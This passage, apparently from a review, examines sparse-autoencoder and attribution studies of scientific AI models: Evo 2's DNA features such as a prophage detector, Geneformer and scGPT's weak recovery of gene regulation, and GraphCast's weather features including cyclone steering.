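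Circuit tracing might also carry over to this architecture. If a researcher holds every g at its value from the original run, the formula above becomes a plain weighted sum of v, much as a language model's attention does when its scores are fixed. As with ESM-2, the circuit would then not explain what determines which information the model moves.

### An autoencoder on layer 26

Goodfire and the Arc Institute trained their main autoencoder on activations from the 7-billion-parameter model, taken after layer 26 of 32, a convolutional layer. The autoencoder expands each activation into 32,768 features. They trained it on a billion activations, half from bacteria and archaea and half from eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi). It uses the TopK design, except that the limit of 64 active features is an average over a batch of letters, so a letter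 in a complicated region can have more and others fewer.

Goodfire trained autoencoders on both attention and convolutional layers, and focused on layer 26 because its features looked the most interesting at first inspection. That is later than the layers it usually chooses in language models. Goodfire suggests this is because choosing among four letters takes fewer final layers than choosing among a large vocabulary. Picking a layer by eye favours features that biologists already recognise. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* evaluated Evo 2 more systematically, using 55 tests built from annotations of the human genome. Autoencoder features, especially those from intermediate layers, were more interpretable than raw activations in 42 of the tests.

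To label features, Brixi and colleagues mostly used a method they call contrastive feature search. They started with a concept, ran the model on DNA with and without it, and looked for the features whose activity differed most. InterPLM worked in the opposite direction, from features to concepts.

| Feature | How the researchers selected it | How they checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Coding regions, introns, exon starts and ends | Annotated segments of human chromosome 1 | Precision, recall and F1 on 1,000 human genes |
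| Viral DNA integrated in bacterial genomes | Regions of 100 microbial genomes that the program geNomad labels as viral | Comparison with other regions of the same genomes; separate annotations of *E. coli* |
| Protein helices and strands | Correlation with the structures of proteins that *E. coli* genes encode | Overlay on predicted structures of a few proteins |
| Frameshifts and premature stops | Artificial mutations at 100 human sites | Precision, recall and F1 on 500 other sequences |
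| Binding sites of gene-regulating proteins | Recurring patterns in 1,000 stretches of DNA just before human genes | Comparison with a database of known binding sites |

Exons are the parts of a gene that remain in the final RNA message, and introns are the parts that the cell cuts out. To find features for them, Brixi and colleagues scored each feature by

Σᵢ fᵢ (4mᵢ − 3),

where fᵢ is its activity at letter i, and mᵢ is 1 inside the annotated element and 0 outside. Activity outside an element therefore costs three times as much as activity inside it earns. They then inspected the best candidates by eye.

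Some of these checks are easier to pass than they look. For exon starts, Brixi and colleagues counted the first 25 letters of each exon as correct, a definition they chose after seeing where the feature was active. They also tested the exon and intron features on a woolly mammoth gene. The mammoth's genome was not in Evo 2's training data, but the African elephant's was, and the exon positions used for comparison also came from the elephant. A more impressive result is that the feature for human coding regions is also active on bacterial genes, which are only distantly related to human ones and rarely contain introns.

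The feature for viral DNA, number 19746, got the most attention. Viruses that infect bacteria sometimes insert their DNA into the host's genome, and biologists call the insert a prophage. In *E. coli*, the feature was active on annotated prophages. It was also active on CRISPR spacers, short pieces of DNA from earlier infections that bacteria store between repeated sequences. When Brixi and colleagues scrambled the spacers, the feature stayed just as active. They conclude that Evo 2 associates spacers with viruses and hasn't simply memorised viral sequences. But the result also shows that the feature doesn't need viral DNA, since it responds to scrambled DNA between CRISPR repeats, where viral DNA is usually found.

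Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* displays such features across about 100 bacterial genomes, ranked by how well they match annotations. Goodfire also released the autoencoder as *Evo 2 Layer 26 Mixed*, which allowed outsiders to test it.

### The viral feature in 80 genomes

For *LAMBDA*, a benchmark of how well DNA models find prophages, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) ran Evo 2 and the published autoencoder on 80 bacterial genomes from 47 species, with 386 known prophages. In some genomes, feature 19746 was active in the prophages and quiet elsewhere. In others, it gave a noisy signal throughout or a few scattered activations unrelated to prophages.

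They scored each method by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). If TP and TN are the numbers of correct positive and negative calls, and FP and FN the numbers of false ones, then

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is chance and −1 is wrong every time. The measure suits prophages because they take up a small part of most genomes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 stretches of DNA belong to prophages. A program that never reports any is right 95% of the time, but its MCC is 0 by convention. If a program finds 35 of the 50 and raises 15 false alarms, its MCC is

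(35 · 935 − 15 · 15) / (50 · 950) ≈ 0.68.

Feature 19746 had a mean MCC of 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a small neural network that Lindsey and colleagues trained to find prophages from Evo 2's activations. In the example, the feature would find about 33 of the 50 stretches instead of 35, with about 17 false alarms instead of 15. Both scores include the same kind of clean-up, in which a program smooths the signal, merges nearby hits and drops short ones. This clean-up matters more than the choice of method, since it raised the neural network's score from 0.439 to 0.680.

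For one number out of 32,768, the feature detects prophages well. Nobody trained it to find them, although Brixi and colleagues used labels to select it. Still, a biologist has no reason to use it for this purpose. geNomad, the program that supplied those labels, scored 0.794, and ProkBERT-mini, a DNA model with only 110 million parameters, scored 0.658 after training similar to the Evo 2 network's. All the scores may be somewhat low because the list of known prophages is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues reviewed 305 unlisted regions that at least two models had flagged, and judged 22 to be likely prophages and another 92 possible ones.

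The feature works less well as an explanation. If it represented prophages in general, it should work across bacteria, but it fails on some genomes, and a good average hides those failures. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Evo 2 may have seen too little DNA from some groups of bacteria, or that it may spread the signal over several features. The label may also be too broad. Contrastive search picks the feature with the largest average difference, so it can pick one that responds strongly to a single common kind of prophage.

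Comparing the feature with the neural network genome by genome would help distinguish these explanations. If the network succeeds on a genome where the feature fails, the information is in the activations, so a lack of training data can't explain the feature's failure. If both fail, a lack of training data becomes a more likely explanation.

LAMBDA also includes an untrained-model control, but for whole activations rather than for the feature. On fragments of 2,000 letters, half of them viral, a linear probe scored 0.951 on Evo 2's activations and 0.618 on those of a randomly initialised copy. Training clearly taught the model something about viral DNA, but a fair amount of the signal is also present in the untrained copy. Letter proportions alone don't explain the signal, because the Evo 2 classifier scored close to zero on shuffled fragments of this length.

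### Filtering structural variants

Structural variants are insertions, deletions and other rearrangements of at least 50 letters. Programs that look for them in sequencing data also report some that aren't there. In *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering*, Kalra, Paulin and Sedlazeck (2026) compared ways of removing these false reports. They trained their own autoencoders on layer 26 of Evo 2 instead of using the published one, and chose a version with 4,096 features.

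| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Keep every reported variant | 93.8% |
| Reject variants that activate features typical of false reports | 91.1% |
| Neural network on the features | 92.4% |
| Random forest on 15 standard measurements | 95.7% |

So filtering with Evo 2's features was worse than not filtering, although Kalra and colleagues tested the features on a slightly smaller set of variants. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, did better using measurements such as the number of DNA reads that support a variant.

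The comparison is a poor measure of what Evo 2 has learned. Kalra and colleagues gave it the standard human reference sequence around each variant, not the reads from the person's own DNA. Its features could therefore reveal which kinds of places tend to produce false reports, but only the random forest had evidence of whether the person has the variant.

Some features were easy to interpret. One was active on deletions of Alu elements, repeats of about 300 letters that are very common in the human genome. Of the deletions that activated it, 98.7% overlapped annotated Alu elements. Evo 2 had evidently learned to recognise Alu even though repeats had low weight in its training. Existing software can find Alu elements, so geneticists learn something about the model from this feature but nothing new about the genome.

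### Changing one letter at a time

Geneticists could already question a DNA model without looking inside it. In in-silico mutagenesis, they replace one letter, compute

Δ = log p(changed sequence) − log p(original sequence),

and repeat this for every position and every alternative letter. A strongly negative Δ means that the model considers the change unlikely, often because evolution has preserved the original.

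Brixi and colleagues did this, without an autoencoder or labels, around the starts of about a thousand genes in each of 36 species. Changes to the start codon, the three letters that begin a protein, lowered the probability sharply. After the start codon, changes to the third letter of each codon had less effect than changes to the first two, which fits the genetic code, since the third letter often makes no difference to the amino acid. The probability was also sensitive to changes in a stretch before the gene, where the cell's protein-making machinery attaches.

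Medical geneticists use the same score to judge whether a mutation causes disease. *Beyond the Black Box* applied it to variants of ACVRL1, a gene involved in an inherited blood vessel disorder, and got an AUROC of 0.797. The estimate is rough because only 13 of the 309 variants were probably harmless. On 39 variants that several tools could score, Evo 2 reached 0.708, compared with 0.935 for the specialised model AlphaMissense.

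Evo 2's activations contain information that the Δ score misses. Brixi and colleagues trained a classifier on these activations for mutations in the coding parts of the breast cancer gene BRCA1. It reached 0.94, beating the Δ score. Goodfire has since trained one probe for disease-causing variants across the whole genome. Both methods need labelled variants, and neither by itself shows why it classifies a variant as it does.

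Features can help with that explanation. Two mutations may have the same Δ even though one disrupts the removal of an intron and the other shifts the reading frame, so that the cell misreads every later codon. The frameshift feature responds to the second kind of damage and much less to milder mutations. Features also take less computation over long stretches. Testing every single-letter substitution in the *E. coli* genome takes about 14 million runs of the model, whereas computing the activity of every feature at every position takes 93 runs on pieces of 50,000 letters.

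Mutagenesis measures an effect on the model's output, which most of the checks on Evo 2's features don't. But if either of two copies of a motif is enough for the prediction, changing only one has little effect, so both look unimportant.

The two methods work best together, when researchers change the DNA and measure a feature's activity instead of the model's output. Brixi and colleagues did this when they scrambled the CRISPR spacers and when they introduced frameshifts. The same kind of experiment could show what feature 19746 responds to in the genomes where it is noisy. If its activity there depends on a particular gene, such as one for the enzyme that inserts viral DNA, biologists could replace the label "prophage" with a narrower one and test it on new genomes.

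## Single-cell models: readable features without causal gene regulation

Nearly all the cells in a human body contain the same DNA, so Evo 2 would receive the same input for a neuron as for a liver cell. The cells differ in which genes are active. Biologists measure this with single-cell RNA sequencing, which counts the RNA molecules from each gene in one cell. Geneformer and scGPT are transformers trained on such counts from about 30 million and 33 million cells. Their developers proposed that attention scores could reveal which genes control others. Researchers have since found plenty of recognisable biology inside both models, but very little evidence of this gene regulation.

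### Turning a cell into tokens

Geneformer and scGPT treat each gene as a token, so every layer holds one activation per gene, and most tools for text models work on them with few changes. Genes have no natural order, and the two models handle this differently. Geneformer sorts a cell's genes from most to least active, so a gene's activity appears only as its place in the list. Its input is the same whether three genes have activities of 50, 20 and 3 or 50, 20 and 19. scGPT combines a code for each gene's identity with a code for its activity, for up to 1,200 genes per cell.

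Like ESM-2, both models learn by predicting hidden parts of their input. Geneformer predicts which gene belongs at a hidden position in the list, and scGPT predicts how active a given gene is.

### Co-expression and regulation

A gene regulatory network is a map of which genes control which. Transcription factors, proteins that attach to DNA and raise or lower the activity of particular genes, exert much of this control. An arrow from gene R to gene A means that changing R changes A. Co-expression is a weaker relation in which the activities of two genes rise and fall together from cell to cell.

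Suppose R activates both A and B:

A = R + e₁, B = R + e₂,

where R has a variance of 1 and e₁ and e₂ are independent noise with a variance of 0.25. The correlation between A and B is 1/1.25 = 0.8, although neither affects the other. If a biologist switches off A, nothing happens to B. If she switches off R, both fall. A model that has to fill in a hidden A can do well by using B, and its training gives it little reason to find out that R is responsible.

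The direction of an arrow can be impossible to recover from undisturbed cells. If all the quantities are normally distributed, the reverse arrow, R = 0.8A + noise with a variance of 0.2, produces the same data for R and A. Measuring other genes can sometimes reveal the direction, as can noise that isn't normally distributed, but changing one gene and measuring the other tests it much more directly.

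### Features for cell types and pathways

Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, trained sparse autoencoders on scGPT and on scVI, a smaller model that isn't a transformer. They used one activation for each whole cell. They also developed a new method for labelling the features. For each feature, they took the cells that activated it most and found similar cells that didn't activate it. They then replaced one gene's activity at a time with that gene's value in the similar cell, and based the label on the genes whose replacement weakened the feature most.

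An immunologist judged 20 features and 20 neurons from each model without knowing which were which, and could interpret more of the features than the neurons. One feature responded to cytotoxic lymphocytes, immune cells that kill other cells. But nearly half of the features had no interpretation from either the immunologist or an automatic comparison with known pathways.

In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), Ihor Kendiukhov of the University of Tübingen studied every layer of both transformers. Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that most activated each feature and tested whether they overlapped with an entry in five biological databases more than chance would explain. For example, if a pathway contains 40 of 2,000 genes, a random set of 20 includes four or more of them only about once in 2,000 tries.

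| | Geneformer | scGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 18 | 12 |
| Features that became active | 82,525 | 24,527 |
| Features that matched at least one database entry | 52.4% | 31.0% |

One Geneformer feature responds most to CDK1, CDC20 and other cell-division genes. Switching off single features in layer 11 had a fairly specific effect. For the median of 50 features, the output changed 2.36 times as much for genes in the feature's annotated group as for other genes. The same test on scGPT showed no such difference, but it set every gene's activity to 1.0, so the result is weak evidence about that model.

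*Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* reports a higher match rate for another model, AIDO.Cell, of about 64% for features, compared with 34% for raw activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* found both biological and technical signals among the features of scGPT, Geneformer and a third model.

These match rates show that the features are organised, but genes in the same pathway tend to be active together, so a model that had learned only co-expression would also do well on this test. The claim that Geneformer represents 82,525 concepts in 1,152 dimensions is also too strong. That total counts features across 18 layers, each with its own 1,152 dimensions, and Kendiukhov set the dictionary size at 4,608 features per layer. Running the same analysis on an untrained model would better show how much of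 the structure comes from learning.

Matches with gene regulation were much rarer. In Geneformer's first layer, Kendiukhov's supplementary tables list 10,153 matches with biological processes in the Gene Ontology database, 155 with a regulator's known target genes, and 42 with individual regulator–target pairs. The databases differ in size, so the counts aren't directly comparable, and testing for regulation required an experiment.

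### Testing features on cells with a silenced gene

Replogle and colleagues had used CRISPR interference (CRISPRi) to lower the activity of thousands of individual genes in K562, a line of leukaemia cells. Kendiukhov ran Geneformer on 20 cells for each of 100 silenced genes and looked for features whose activity differed from that in normal cells. Forty-eight of these genes were regulators listed in TRRUST, a database of transcription factors and their targets. For each regulator, he tested whether the features that responded represented its known targets.

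Silencing changed at least one feature for 92 of the 100 genes, but the response matched the known targets for only 3 of the 48 regulators (6.2%). Kendiukhov had set the threshold for success at 30%. He then retrained the autoencoder on a mixture of K562 and healthy cells from several tissues. This time 5 of the 48 matched, but none of the original three was among them, so the increase looks more like chance than improvement.

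Kendiukhov concludes that the limit is in Geneformer, not the autoencoder. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. On average, only 2.5 features responded to each silenced gene, which leaves few opportunities for a match, and TRRUST lists only a fraction of the true targets. Geneformer also received cells in which the silencing had already taken effect, so if a regulator's targets had changed noticeably, features for those genes should have responded even if the model had learned nothing about regulation. The low score may therefore mean that many of the listed targets hardly changed in K562 cells. Comparing the raw measurements with TRRUST would show how many regulators could have passed the test.

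### What attention scores add

Attention gives a score to every pair of genes, so it seems an obvious place to look for which genes regulate which. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested this on the same screen. For each silenced gene, it used Geneformer's attention between that gene and about 2,000 others to predict which of the others would change. It compared these predictions with ones based on the ordinary correlation between the two genes, and with ones based on properties of the other gene alone: its average activity, its variance, and the share of cells in which sequencing missed it. Kendiukhov repeated the test in RPE1, a line of retinal cells.

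| Predictor (AUROC) | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variance of the other gene | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| All three single-gene properties | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change from adding attention to these | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

A gene's variance is the same whichever gene the biologists silence, but it predicts well because some genes respond to almost any disturbance. Adding attention did not improve those predictions, even in RPE1 cells, where attention clearly beat correlation. But the test is hard for any score based on pairs of genes, and perhaps even the true network would add little. Kendiukhov acknowledges that he had no positive control, meaning a case in which the method recovers regulation known to exist.

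The attention scores seem mostly to reflect how active and variable each gene is, so "co-expression" is also not quite the right word for what they contain. When Kendiukhov removed the part that each gene pair's co-expression could explain, 97% of the agreement with TRRUST remained. When he removed what single-gene properties could explain, about 76% of the above-chance agreement disappeared. Kendiukhov gave the peer-reviewed version, *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* (2026), a more careful title, claiming only that attention adds no value over gene-level features for predicting the targets of a perturbation.

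Kendiukhov also switched off some of Geneformer's 324 attention heads, each of which produces its own set of attention scores. Removing the 50 heads that agreed best with TRRUST lowered the AUROC from 0.704 to 0.701, which was within the noise, while removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. He infers that the apparently regulatory heads matter less than random ones, but there may be a simpler explanation. The starting value of 0.704 is the one he reports for attention in layer 13. If he measured the effect there, switching off heads in later layers couldn't change it, and most of the heads that agree with TRRUST are in late layers.

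### Predictions no better than averages

If a model contained a usable regulatory network, it should be able to predict what happens when biologists change a gene. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested five single-cell foundation models, including Geneformer and scGPT, and two other neural networks.

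In one task, the models trained on the effects of activating 100 single genes and 62 pairs, and had to predict the effects of 62 further pairs. The baseline simply added the two single effects:

ŷ = y_A + y_B − y_control,

where each y is a list of average gene activities. Every model had a substantially larger error than this sum. The researchers then looked for pairs whose joint effect differs from the sum. No model found them better than a baseline that predicts no change at all. For most genes, scGPT predicted the same activity whichever pair the biologists had activated.

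Another task used CRISPRi data and required models to predict the effect of silencing a gene that was not silenced in the training data. No neural network consistently beat either of the two baselines, which were a linear model and the average of all the effects in the training data.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also put the vectors that scGPT had learned for each gene into the linear model. With these vectors, the linear model did at least as well as scGPT itself, but not consistently better than it did with vectors computed from the training data. The best method was a linear model that first learned from silencing experiments in a different cell line. Vectors learned from millions of undisturbed cells were little better than random ones.

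Other benchmarks had similar results. *Systema* found that simple averages performed about as well as scGPT and two other models across ten datasets. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) reports a simple baseline that beat the best deep-learning models. However, the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* cites newer benchmarks that include measures on which foundation models do better, and it considers the question open.

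### Tools, models or data

The internal and behavioural results support each other because they could be wrong for different reasons. If an autoencoder missed a regulatory network that the model has, the model should still predict the effects of silencing genes well. If the bad predictions came from a poor output stage, the network should still be visible inside the model. Researchers have found neither good predictions nor a visible network. The two lines of evidence aren't fully independent, though, because both rely heavily on K562, a cancer cell line, and Geneformer's developers left cancer cells out of its training data. Posner and colleagues cite both sets of results as evidence for building mechanisms into models during training.

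The tools may still have failed. Kendiukhov used one autoencoder design and switched off one feature at a time, whereas regulators often act together. In *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, Schuster (2025) shows how to check this. She simulated data from known variables and examined when autoencoders recover them.

The training data may instead have contained the necessary information, but the models didn't learn it because the gap-filling task rewards any good predictor of the missing gene. Or the information may not be in the data, as in the example of R and A. Developers can change the training task cheaply, but filling in missing data would require someone to pay for more experiments. The success of the linear model that learned from another cell line favours the missing-data explanation, although that model may only have learned which silenced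 genes have similar effects.

Researchers could separate these explanations by training two copies of the same model on equal numbers of cells, one on undisturbed cells and the other on cells with silenced genes. They could then run the same analyses on both copies and test their predictions for genes that neither had seen silenced. If only the second copy predicts well and contains the known causal links between genes, the data were the problem. If it predicts well but the tools find no causal links, the tools may be at fault. If neither copy predicts well, the design or the training task needs to change. The model in *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models*, which is built to predict the results of unseen perturbation experiments, would be a good candidate for the same analyses on real data.

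### A simulated cell with a known network

The closest thing to this experiment so far is a simulation by Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*. They generated cells with 128 genes from a gene network they had specified. They trained scGPT from scratch on 8 million unaltered cells, then joined it to a second model, STATE, and trained the combination on data that included a million cells with one altered gene each.

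In the simulator, gene activities x change on average at the rate Ax plus a constant, where the matrix A contains the arrows. An intervention adds a vector γ, which is zero except at the altered gene. Its direct effect is Aγ. Once the cell settles, the average rate of change is zero again, so the total effect on x is

−A⁻¹γ,

which includes effects that pass through other genes.

The researchers used attribution, which traces one predicted gene activity back through the layers and divides it among the inputs that contributed to it. They compared the results with the true network and with 999 rewired versions in which every gene kept its number of incoming and outgoing arrows. Attribution to the altered gene's normal activity matched the true network's direct arrows modestly but significantly better than it matched those of the rewired networks (p = 0.001). It didn't recover total effects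 or whether an arrow raises or lowers activity.

The measured changes in the simulated cells matched the network far better than anything derived from the model, so the data contained information that the model had only partly learned. The model's predictions were also mediocre, with an error across all genes of 0.855, compared with 0.606 for predicting the average of the altered cells. It is therefore hard to blame only the attribution method for the poor match. Training on interventions doesn't guarantee that a model learns the network, at least with this design. The simulation is much simpler than a real cell, and the experiment had no matching model trained only on undisturbed cells.

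Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also tried a more realistic check, in which an analyst knows the direct targets only among the six genes that change most. Attribution easily beat random targets but did no better on the true network than on the rewired ones. It had picked out genes that respond strongly, much as variance does in Kendiukhov's test, so a comparison with random targets alone would have wrongly suggested that it could identify direct targets.

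Attribution was more useful for spotting bad predictions. Predictions tended to be better when a larger share of them came from the input describing the intervention (rank correlation 0.90, or 0.67 after controlling for simple properties of the output). In a separate test on real cells, attribution showed that classifiers built on scGPT and on a family of adapted language models relied on known marker genes for each cell type.

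### Kendiukhov's case for biological models

Despite his negative results, Kendiukhov urges interpretability researchers to work on biological models. His main reason is that these models may have learned how genes, cells and tissues work together, and that extracting this knowledge could greatly advance human biology and medicine. Biology also offers an external check that language lacks. If someone claims to have found a circuit for gene regulation, experiments that silence genes can show whether it matches the cell. The models are also small enough to study exhaustively; the Geneformer he used has 316 million parameters. He thinks understanding them is less risky than understanding chatbots, because insight into chatbots could speed up the development of more dangerous systems. He also believes that existing models contain far more biology than their outputs reveal, and that building larger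 ones is therefore premature.

The argument about checking is the strongest, and his own work supports it, since a researcher working on text could hardly have tested attention against thousands of experiments. But the check is weakest for gene regulation, where it matters most. Pathway databases are good enough to confirm familiar biology, but the reference data on regulation are so incomplete that a failed match may reflect a flaw in the model, the tool or the database. Simulated cells solve this problem but are less realistic.

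The claim about hidden knowledge has less support. Kendiukhov reports that 40% of the 20 most connected features in Geneformer's layer 5 match no known pathway, and suggests that the most interesting discoveries may be among them. But about 48% of all features in that layer have no match in Kendiukhov's atlas, so the most connected features are not unusually likely to be unmatched. Kendiukhov considers single-cell models a richer source of biology than structure predictors, which he values mostly for their outputs. Yet structure predictors do their own task very well, and a model that predicts what a gene does no better than an average is a doubtful source of new facts about genes. Single-cell models may still be useful for developing interpretability tools, because researchers can find out when their interpretations are wrong.

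## GraphCast: weather features on a mesh

Meteorologists can check what they find inside a model more easily than cell biologists can, because they have decades of global weather records, archives of past cyclones and equations that relate wind to pressure. Researchers have used all three to study GraphCast, Google DeepMind's graph network for weather forecasting.

### From grid to mesh and back

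GraphCast (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) takes in two states of the atmosphere, the current one and the one from six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours ahead. Each state covers a grid of 1,038,240 points, with 227 values per point: 5 for the surface and 6 for each of 37 levels above it. For a ten-day forecast, GraphCast takes 40 steps, feeding each prediction back in as input for the next. In tests on past weather, it beat the leading conventional forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures.

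Points on a latitude–longitude grid crowd together near the poles, so GraphCast does most of its computing on a mesh of 40,962 evenly spaced nodes. Its designers started with an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces and 12 corners, and did six rounds of dividing every triangle into four. They kept the edges from every stage, so the mesh has both long and short edges.

An encoder transfers the weather from the grid to the mesh. Then come 16 rounds of message passing, each of which updates the vector vᵢ of node i by

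vᵢ ← vᵢ + N(vᵢ, Σⱼ E(eⱼᵢ, vⱼ, vᵢ)).

Here eⱼᵢ is the vector of the edge from node j to node i, and the sum runs over all nodes with an edge to i. The small network E computes a message for each edge, and a second small network, N, combines the messages with the node's own vector. After the last round, a decoder transfers the result back to the grid and adds it to the current state of the atmosphere.

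The encoder and decoder produce much of the forecast on their own. When Beylich and colleagues skipped all 16 rounds, the predicted changes in pressure patterns about 5.5 km up still had a correlation of 0.82 with those in the full forecast. The early rounds correct large patterns, and the later ones add finer detail. Activations from the middle of the network therefore reflect a partly finished forecast.

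### Naming features by their periods and maps

MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, ran GraphCast for one step from every six-hourly ERA5 state over 40 years. They saved the vector of 512 numbers at each node after layer 8, 2.39 billion vectors in all, and trained TopK autoencoders of several sizes on them. Most of their results come from an autoencoder with 4,096 features, of which 32 can be active at a node.

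The standard autoencoder worked on the mesh without changes, but it treats all nodes alike, even though some have many more connections than others. MacMillan and Ouellette also left out the edge vectors, which would have taken about ten times as much storage, so their features cover only part of the information passed between rounds.

GraphCast's data has no text to read, so the researchers looked for regular cycles in each feature's average activity over the globe. These averages had clear peaks at periods of half a day, a day, half a year and a year. The half-day peak arises because a feature for daytime conditions can become active first on one side of the planet and then on the other. Similarly, a feature for polar winds can peak in both the northern and the southern winter, which gives a half-year period.

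The researchers then mapped the features with strong cycles. One follows the belt of heavy rain near the equator, and another is active over the dry parts of the ocean. A third becomes active over the Amazon, Africa and Indonesia during daylight in each region, which suggests a link to rainforest. Naming features this way depends on a person recognising the pattern. Meteorologists have names for most patterns of this size, but the method would be harder to use on the fluid-flow model Walrus, because some of its features don't match standard fluid physics.

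The cycles are weak evidence of learning. When MacMillan and Ouellette trained an autoencoder on a randomly initialised GraphCast, its features also had daily and yearly peaks, because the weather data have them. The features' maps differed more. Among the 20 most active features of each model, the trained model's looked like weather patterns, while the untrained copy's mostly covered particular regions. This comparison was made by eye, and scoring how well the untrained copy's features detect storms would make the control much stronger.

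### Sea ice

Two of the yearly features follow the extent of sea ice, one in the Arctic and one in the Antarctic. GraphCast neither receives nor predicts sea ice, so MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that it infers the ice from other quantities. This could improve its predictions of polar temperatures, because sea ice keeps the ocean's heat from the air above.

MacMillan and Ouellette caution that they have shown only a correlation and that a causal analysis is still needed. Simpler explanations are also possible. According to Lam and colleagues, GraphCast's inputs include the time of year, latitude, incoming sunlight, a map of land and sea, and the air temperature two metres above the surface. A feature for cold air over polar ocean would grow and shrink with the ice, and so would one that combined only latitude and season.

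Ice extent in a given month varies from year to year, but sunlight in that month hardly changes. If the Arctic feature is weaker in years with unusually little ice for the season, it can't depend on the time of year alone. Ruling out air temperature is harder and would require comparing places with equally cold air, some over ice and some over open water.

### Finding cyclones among 40,962 nodes

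To test whether features corresponded to particular weather events, MacMillan and Ouellette used a public dataset in which people had outlined tropical cyclones and two other kinds of extreme weather. For each feature, they fitted a probe that uses only the feature's strength at a node to estimate the probability that the node lies in a cyclone. The best feature, number 3243, had an F1 score of 0.48 on data from 2019 to 2021, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron.

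These scores are hard to judge without knowing how rare cyclones are. Only about one node in 10,000 is in a cyclone, so plain accuracy would be even more misleading here than it is for prophages. F1 avoids this problem because it is calculated from precision and recall, neither of which counts the nodes that a probe correctly leaves unflagged. The table gives the F1 of four hypothetical probes on a million nodes, 100 of which are in cyclones.

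| Probe | Cyclone nodes found | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flags every node | 100 | 999,900 | 0.0002 |
| Finds most cyclone nodes, but flags 2% of the others | 90 | 19,998 | 0.009 |
| Finds about half, with as many false alarms | 48 | 52 | 0.48 |

When a probe like the last one flags a node, it is right about half the time, while a random guess would be right once in 10,000. That is impressive for a feature that nobody trained to find cyclones. But MacMillan and Ouellette go too far in calling the neuron's score essentially random. The third probe shows that a signal can score about 0.01 and still find most cyclones, though it is too broad to be useful alone. The measure favours autoencoder features because they are zero at most nodes. A probe on all 512 numbers would be a fairer comparison, and such probes did better than autoencoder features in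 the chess study.

The advantage of autoencoder features over neurons also depends on the kind of weather. For atmospheric rivers, narrow bands of air that carry water vapour away from the tropics, a single neuron scored 0.30, better than the best feature from one of the autoencoders. For blocking, in which an area of high pressure stalls and diverts the usual flow, no feature in any autoencoder scored above 0.1.

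In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026; not the team that studied ESMFold) tested whether the cyclone result depends on a single autoencoder training run. They trained five autoencoders at each of the 16 layers and compared the features with records of 205 cyclones. At layer 8, the best feature's median F1 ranged from 0.345 to 0.512 across the five runs. Each run had a different best feature, and in one run the second-best feature scored only 0.027 lower. GraphCast clearly contains information about where cyclones are, but a single "cyclone feature" is partly a product of the autoencoder.

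The best feature in their main run also detects mature storms better than young ones. For Hurricane Dorian in 2019, it was weak while the storm was forming, reached an F1 of 0.846 on 1 September, and weakened before the storm did.

Liu and colleagues then compared each layer's best feature with the cyclone's position at the time of the input and six hours later. The features matched the earlier position at least as well as the later one up to layer 7, and matched the later position better from layer 8 on, as one would expect if GraphCast updates the storm's position about halfway through its calculation. This result is more reliable than the identity of any one feature because it combines five runs per layer. As Liu and colleagues point out, though, a match doesn't show that GraphCast uses the feature.

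### Strengthening a hurricane

Steering can show that. MacMillan and Ouellette ran a forecast of Hurricane Ida from the point in August 2021 when the storm began to intensify. At each of the forecast's 40 steps, they multiplied feature 3243 at layer 8 by 1 + γ, with γ between −0.5 and 0.5, and left the other features and the autoencoder's error unchanged. Raising γ strengthened the winds and lowered the central pressure, and lowering it did the opposite. The storm followed roughly the same path and still died out over land, except at γ = 0.5, where it grew out of control.

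In most scientific models, damage from steering is hard to notice. Here, the researchers could check the altered forecasts against physical laws. They tested for conservation of mass and for hydrostatic balance, in which the vertical pressure difference supports the weight of the air. They also tested a balance specific to cyclones:

g ∂Z/∂r = v²/r + f v,

where Z is the height at which the air has a given pressure, r is the distance from the eye, v is the speed of the wind around the eye, g is gravity and f depends on latitude. The left side is the inward pressure force, and the right side is the sum of the centrifugal force and the effect of the Earth's rotation.

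Suppose the wind blows at 50 metres per second 50 km from the eye, at a latitude of 28 degrees. The right side is then about 0.053 m/s², so Z must rise 5.4 metres per kilometre away from the eye. If steering raises the wind by 10%, the slope must steepen by about 20%. An edit that changed only the wind would fail this test. In the steered forecasts with moderate values of γ, the wind calculated from the pressure stayed close to the predicted wind.

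This is good evidence that moderate steering leaves the forecast intact. It is weaker evidence that the feature represents a storm with balanced forces, because later layers may correct an unbalanced edit. MacMillan and Ouellette raise this possibility, and it fits the finding of Beylich and colleagues that small-scale winds come into balance only in the later layers. Steering with a random direction of the same size would help test this, because if those forecasts were also balanced, their balance would be little evidence about feature 3243.

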